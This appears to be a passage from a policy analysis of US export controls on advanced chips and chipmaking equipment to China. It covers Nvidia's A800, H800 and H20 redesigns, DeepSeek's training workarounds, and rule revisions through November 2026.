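Estevez conceded part of the critics' case. He said that stopping an American firm from selling something available everywhere achieves nothing, and that he "wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity". But he argued that foreign firms would gain nothing by designing out American parts if allied governments adopted similar rules. He claimed only that the limits on components would slow Chinese substitution, which is much more modest than Allen's claim and has held up better.

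### Was the yard small?

Officials insisted that the rule was narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it a "scalpel approach", and Estevez stressed that China could still make chips for washing machines and car airbags. The rule's breadth surprised many of the companies that commented, and some argued that existing international controls were enough.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The rule covered a small share of the world's chips and, at first, only eleven kinds of machine. But for the factories it covered, it applied to every item subject to US export controls and to the work of every American who might service their machines. Rhodium had warned that a 14-nanometre limit would also affect older chips, because many machines can make both older and advanced ones.

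Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, asked Estevez whether the harm to China's economy might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez said this could be a consideration, but national security would override it. He had already told the audience that "we do not balance trade with national security". Under that principle, the only limit on the range of controlled technologies seems to be officials' judgement about which ones are dangerous.

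### What Chinese factories did next

Allen wrote in the CSIS paper that he thought the United States was trying to put out of business both the 14-nanometre line of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, and the most advanced plants of the memory maker YMTC. He expected that without American spare parts and support teams, these plants might have to slow or halt production. Even if they kept going, he thought other Chinese companies were unlikely to join them soon.

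SMIC had already passed the 14-nanometre threshold before the rule. Rhodium had noted that it was reportedly making chips below 10 nanometres, and in July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a mass-market phone whose main processor SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. The phone showed that the controls had neither stopped SMIC's advanced production nor held it at 14 nanometres.

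SMIC did this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses 13.5-nanometre light and which China could not buy. It used older deep ultraviolet machines, which use 193-nanometre light, and printed the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so more chips fail and each good one costs more. The machines came from ASML, and most were outside American control when SMIC bought them. Critics had pointed to this weakness, though SMIC's early progress also shows that the rule can't have started the effort.

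Chinese memory makers also kept advancing. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, but by early 2025 TechInsights had found YMTC memory with about 270 active layers, more than twice the rule's threshold. It also found that CXMT, another Chinese company, had made 16-nanometre DRAM, which is more advanced than the rule's 18-nanometre limit. CXMT's progress is also evidence against Allen's second prediction.

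Still, the controls appear to have made further progress in logic chips slow and expensive. In December 2025, TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor and concluded that SMIC's latest process was an extension of its 7-nanometre technology, well behind the 5-nanometre process that TSMC had used for mass production since 2020. TSMC was by then starting mass production at 2 nanometres. Production volume was also limited. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's earlier AI chips had contained parts that TSMC made for another customer, so the control on foreign factories had gaps as well.

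China's best chance of getting past this limit is to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls will have given the United States several years in advanced logic, but also given China a strong reason to build the machine.

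## How Nvidia's A800 and H800 met the rule, and how the rule changed

Under the October 2022 rule, Nvidia could keep selling an AI chip to China if the chip was below either of two limits, and it chose to get below the limit on transfer rate. On November 7, 2022, the company confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. According to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), a Chinese distributor listed the A800's link speed as 400 GB/s, down from 600 GB/s on the A100. The A800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100, so it still exceeded the rule's other limit, with a score of 4,992 against 4,800.

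The A800 had a total transfer rate of 464 GB/s, from eight NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each and a 64 GB/s PCIe link. Nvidia cut more than it needed to. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections, and a version with ten would still have met the rule, at 564 GB/s including PCIe. Nvidia also told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, as the rule required.

Nvidia could start on this design early because the August letter had already disclosed the kind of test to expect. The company said the A800 went into production "in Q3". Production therefore began before BIS published the rule if Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, or at most about three weeks afterwards if it meant its own fiscal quarter, which ended in late October.

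In March 2023, Nvidia did the same with the H100. It cut NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s in the Chinese version, the H800. PCIe on this newer generation carries 128 GB/s, so the total was 528 GB/s. The H800 kept the H100's 16-bit speed and therefore its score of about 15,830.

The H800 did lose speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and AI training hardly uses. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, attributes both cuts to regulatory compliance. The 64-bit cut was probably a response to the separate supercomputer rule. About 1,500 H100s would reach that rule's limit of 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers.

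Press reports disagreed about the speed of the H800's links. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, put it at around 300 GB/s, citing a Reuters report that Nvidia had cut the speed by about half. Nvidia declined to give the exact differences. Half of the H100's 900 GB/s would be 450, so the 300 figure may come from mistakenly halving the A100's 600. Zhao and colleagues, whose company ran more than two thousand H800s, give 400 GB/s. They also mention 200 GB/s, but that is the speed in one direction, and BIS counts both directions.

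Chinese companies bought these chips in large numbers. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that these three and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other affected countries had been bringing in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. That would be roughly $3 billion to $3.6 billion in the quarter that had just ended. A year earlier, Nvidia had thought that $400 million a quarter was at risk. Most of the growth came from the worldwide AI boom, but the rule had not closed the Chinese market to Nvidia.

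### What slower links cost

A GPU can work on one batch of numbers while it sends the results of another, so communication adds no time to training if it finishes before the computing does. Cutting the speed of a chip's links by a third therefore doesn't make training a third slower.

Suppose each step of a training run takes 10 milliseconds (ms) of computing and 6 ms of communication at full link speed, and the two can fully overlap. The step then takes 10 ms. The A800's links run at two-thirds of that speed, so communication takes 6 × 600/400 = 9 ms. This is still less than the computing time, so the step still takes 10 ms.

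With the H800's lower interconnect bandwidth, communication takes 6 × 900/400 = 13.5 ms. The GPU waits 3.5 ms in every step, so the run takes 35 percent longer.

In real training runs, a GPU sometimes needs a result from another GPU before it can continue, so computation and communication can't overlap. If none of the communication in this example could overlap with computation, the step would take 16 ms at full speed, 19 ms with the A800's cut and 23.5 ms with the H800's. However, NVLink usually connects only the eight GPUs inside one server. Traffic between servers uses a separate network, which Nvidia's cuts did not slow.

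A developer can also rewrite the software to send less data. In the H800 example, sending 26 percent less would bring communication time back to 10 ms and remove the delay.

### How DeepSeek worked around the H800's links

DeepSeek trained its V3 language model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), through a design called "mixture of experts". Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. This saves a lot of computation but creates a lot of traffic between GPUs, because the experts are on different ones.

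Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the weak NVLink. In this method, several GPUs split the arithmetic of a single layer, then combine their partial results before starting the next one. The GPUs must exchange data often, and it is hard to overlap those exchanges with computation. DeepSeek still sometimes used the method when running the finished model.

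DeepSeek instead gave different layers to different GPUs and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that let the GPUs compute while data moved to and from the experts, as in the 10 ms example. It also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data compared with 16-bit numbers. The results came back in a 16-bit format because they needed more accuracy.

Another method, node-limited routing, reduced traffic between servers. DeepSeek put the experts in eight groups of 32, one group per server, and allowed each token to go to at most four servers. A token needed by several experts in the same server crossed the network once, and NVLink then distributed it within the server. If sending a token to one server takes time *t*, sending it to all its experts takes at most 4*t* instead of 8*t*.

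This method would be at least as useful on an H100, so the export rule should not get credit for it. The paper nonetheless presents it as part of the adaptation to the H800. Even after Nvidia's cut, NVLink on the H800 was about four times as fast as the network between servers. On an H100 it would be about nine times as fast.

With these workarounds, DeepSeek used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or about 15 percent, to manage communication during training, which left fewer for computation. Its engineers asked chip designers to add dedicated hardware for managing communication.

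The 600 GB/s limit did not stop DeepSeek, a skilled Chinese developer, from training a leading model. It took away one common training method and made others more valuable. It is unclear how much extra time or money DeepSeek needed because of the limit, since Zhao and colleagues do not compare the run with one on H100s.

V3 is much weaker evidence about the export controls as a whole. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the network to just over two thousand. The paper does not specify the constraints. By the time DeepSeek released V3, Nvidia had been unable to sell H800s freely in China for more than a year. A model trained on chips from the period when Nvidia could legally sell them there can't show how developers fare once the supply stops, and it has no bearing on the controls on chipmaking equipment.

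### The October 2023 revision

On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the transfer test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that a chip would now need a licence if it exceeded either of two limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the details. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the tests are:

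1. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is the new name for the performance score in the 2022 rule.
2. A TPP of 1,600 or more, together with a performance density of 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by counting the memory packaged beside the processor.

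BIS added the density test because customers could otherwise make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them. Suppose Nvidia had cut an A800 in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy two. But the area would also halve, so the density would stay at about 6.04 and each half would still need a licence. Density is also a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. As CSET points out, a TPP limit of 1,600 without a density test would have covered old data-centre chips and gaming cards that the government didn't want to control.

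BIS also created a tier just below these limits. Exporters only have to notify BIS before shipping chips in this tier to China, and BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. A data-centre chip falls into the tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density is at least 3.2. Gaming cards need only a notification, even if their TPP is above 4,800.

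| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | No licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence, normally refused |
| H800 | about 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence, normally refused |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification |

The A800 and H800 each exceed both limits. BIS planned for the new rule to take effect in mid-November, but Nvidia reported that the government had applied the requirement to its chips from October 23. Nvidia later released the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower gaming card for China with a TPP just under 4,800.

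BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from buying the chips through other countries. It extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was. A Chinese company could still rent the chips from a foreign cloud provider. CSET pointed out this gap at the time, and BIS asked for public comments on it.

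### Whether the transfer test was a mistake

BIS said it changed the rule because it believed that chips below the old limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET. Its press release also cited public comments, new technology and a review of the first rule's effect on national security.

The original test was defensible because it kept gaming cards out of the rule, and officials could tighten an interim rule later. It was also not obvious that slower links between chips would matter so little. Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 was a clear downgrade for data centres using thousands of chips together.

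But this argument supports a narrow rule better than it supports the test BIS chose. In 2023, BIS protected gaming cards by asking whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres, and it could have done that from the start. The old test also set no limit on a chip's processing speed as long as its links stayed slow. The H800 was more than three times as fast as the A800 at AI arithmetic, with the same NVLink speed, and Nvidia could have made similar gains with each new generation, so it is hard to see the test as a cautious first step towards a fixed limit on Chinese computing power. BIS kept the rule narrow on purpose, but its choice of test was probably a mistake, and it took eleven months after the A800 became public to correct it.

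### What remains in December 2026

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new limits. It had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. According to the company's filing with the US financial regulator, the letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Link speed was therefore part of the controls again, and this time it was enough on its own to require a licence. The US government began granting H20 licences in August 2025, but few sales followed, partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

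The largest relaxation came on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Its example was Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The H100, which the 2022 rule was written partly to keep out of China, is also below both limits.

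Exporters to China still need a licence for these chips, and the conditions are strict:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.
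- The buyer must screen its remote users, and the exporter must list those from China and several other countries.

Licence applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do applications for H200s shipped to China from a third country or sold to a Chinese company's data centre abroad.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported on November 18 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100- and H200-generation chips to China in one quarter of 2026 and then stopped. The company left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

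The rule on Chinese companies abroad became less clear in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Some of that rule's text overlapped with older controls. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China still applied everywhere, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

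In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on rented chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that it will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

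*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which about 760 H100s would reach. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million, so a Chinese company renting a cluster like the one used to train V3 would now be well over the limit.

BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would divert them. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

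The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster. Its official text set the effective date as the day of publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) had described the rule on November 16 as effective immediately. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
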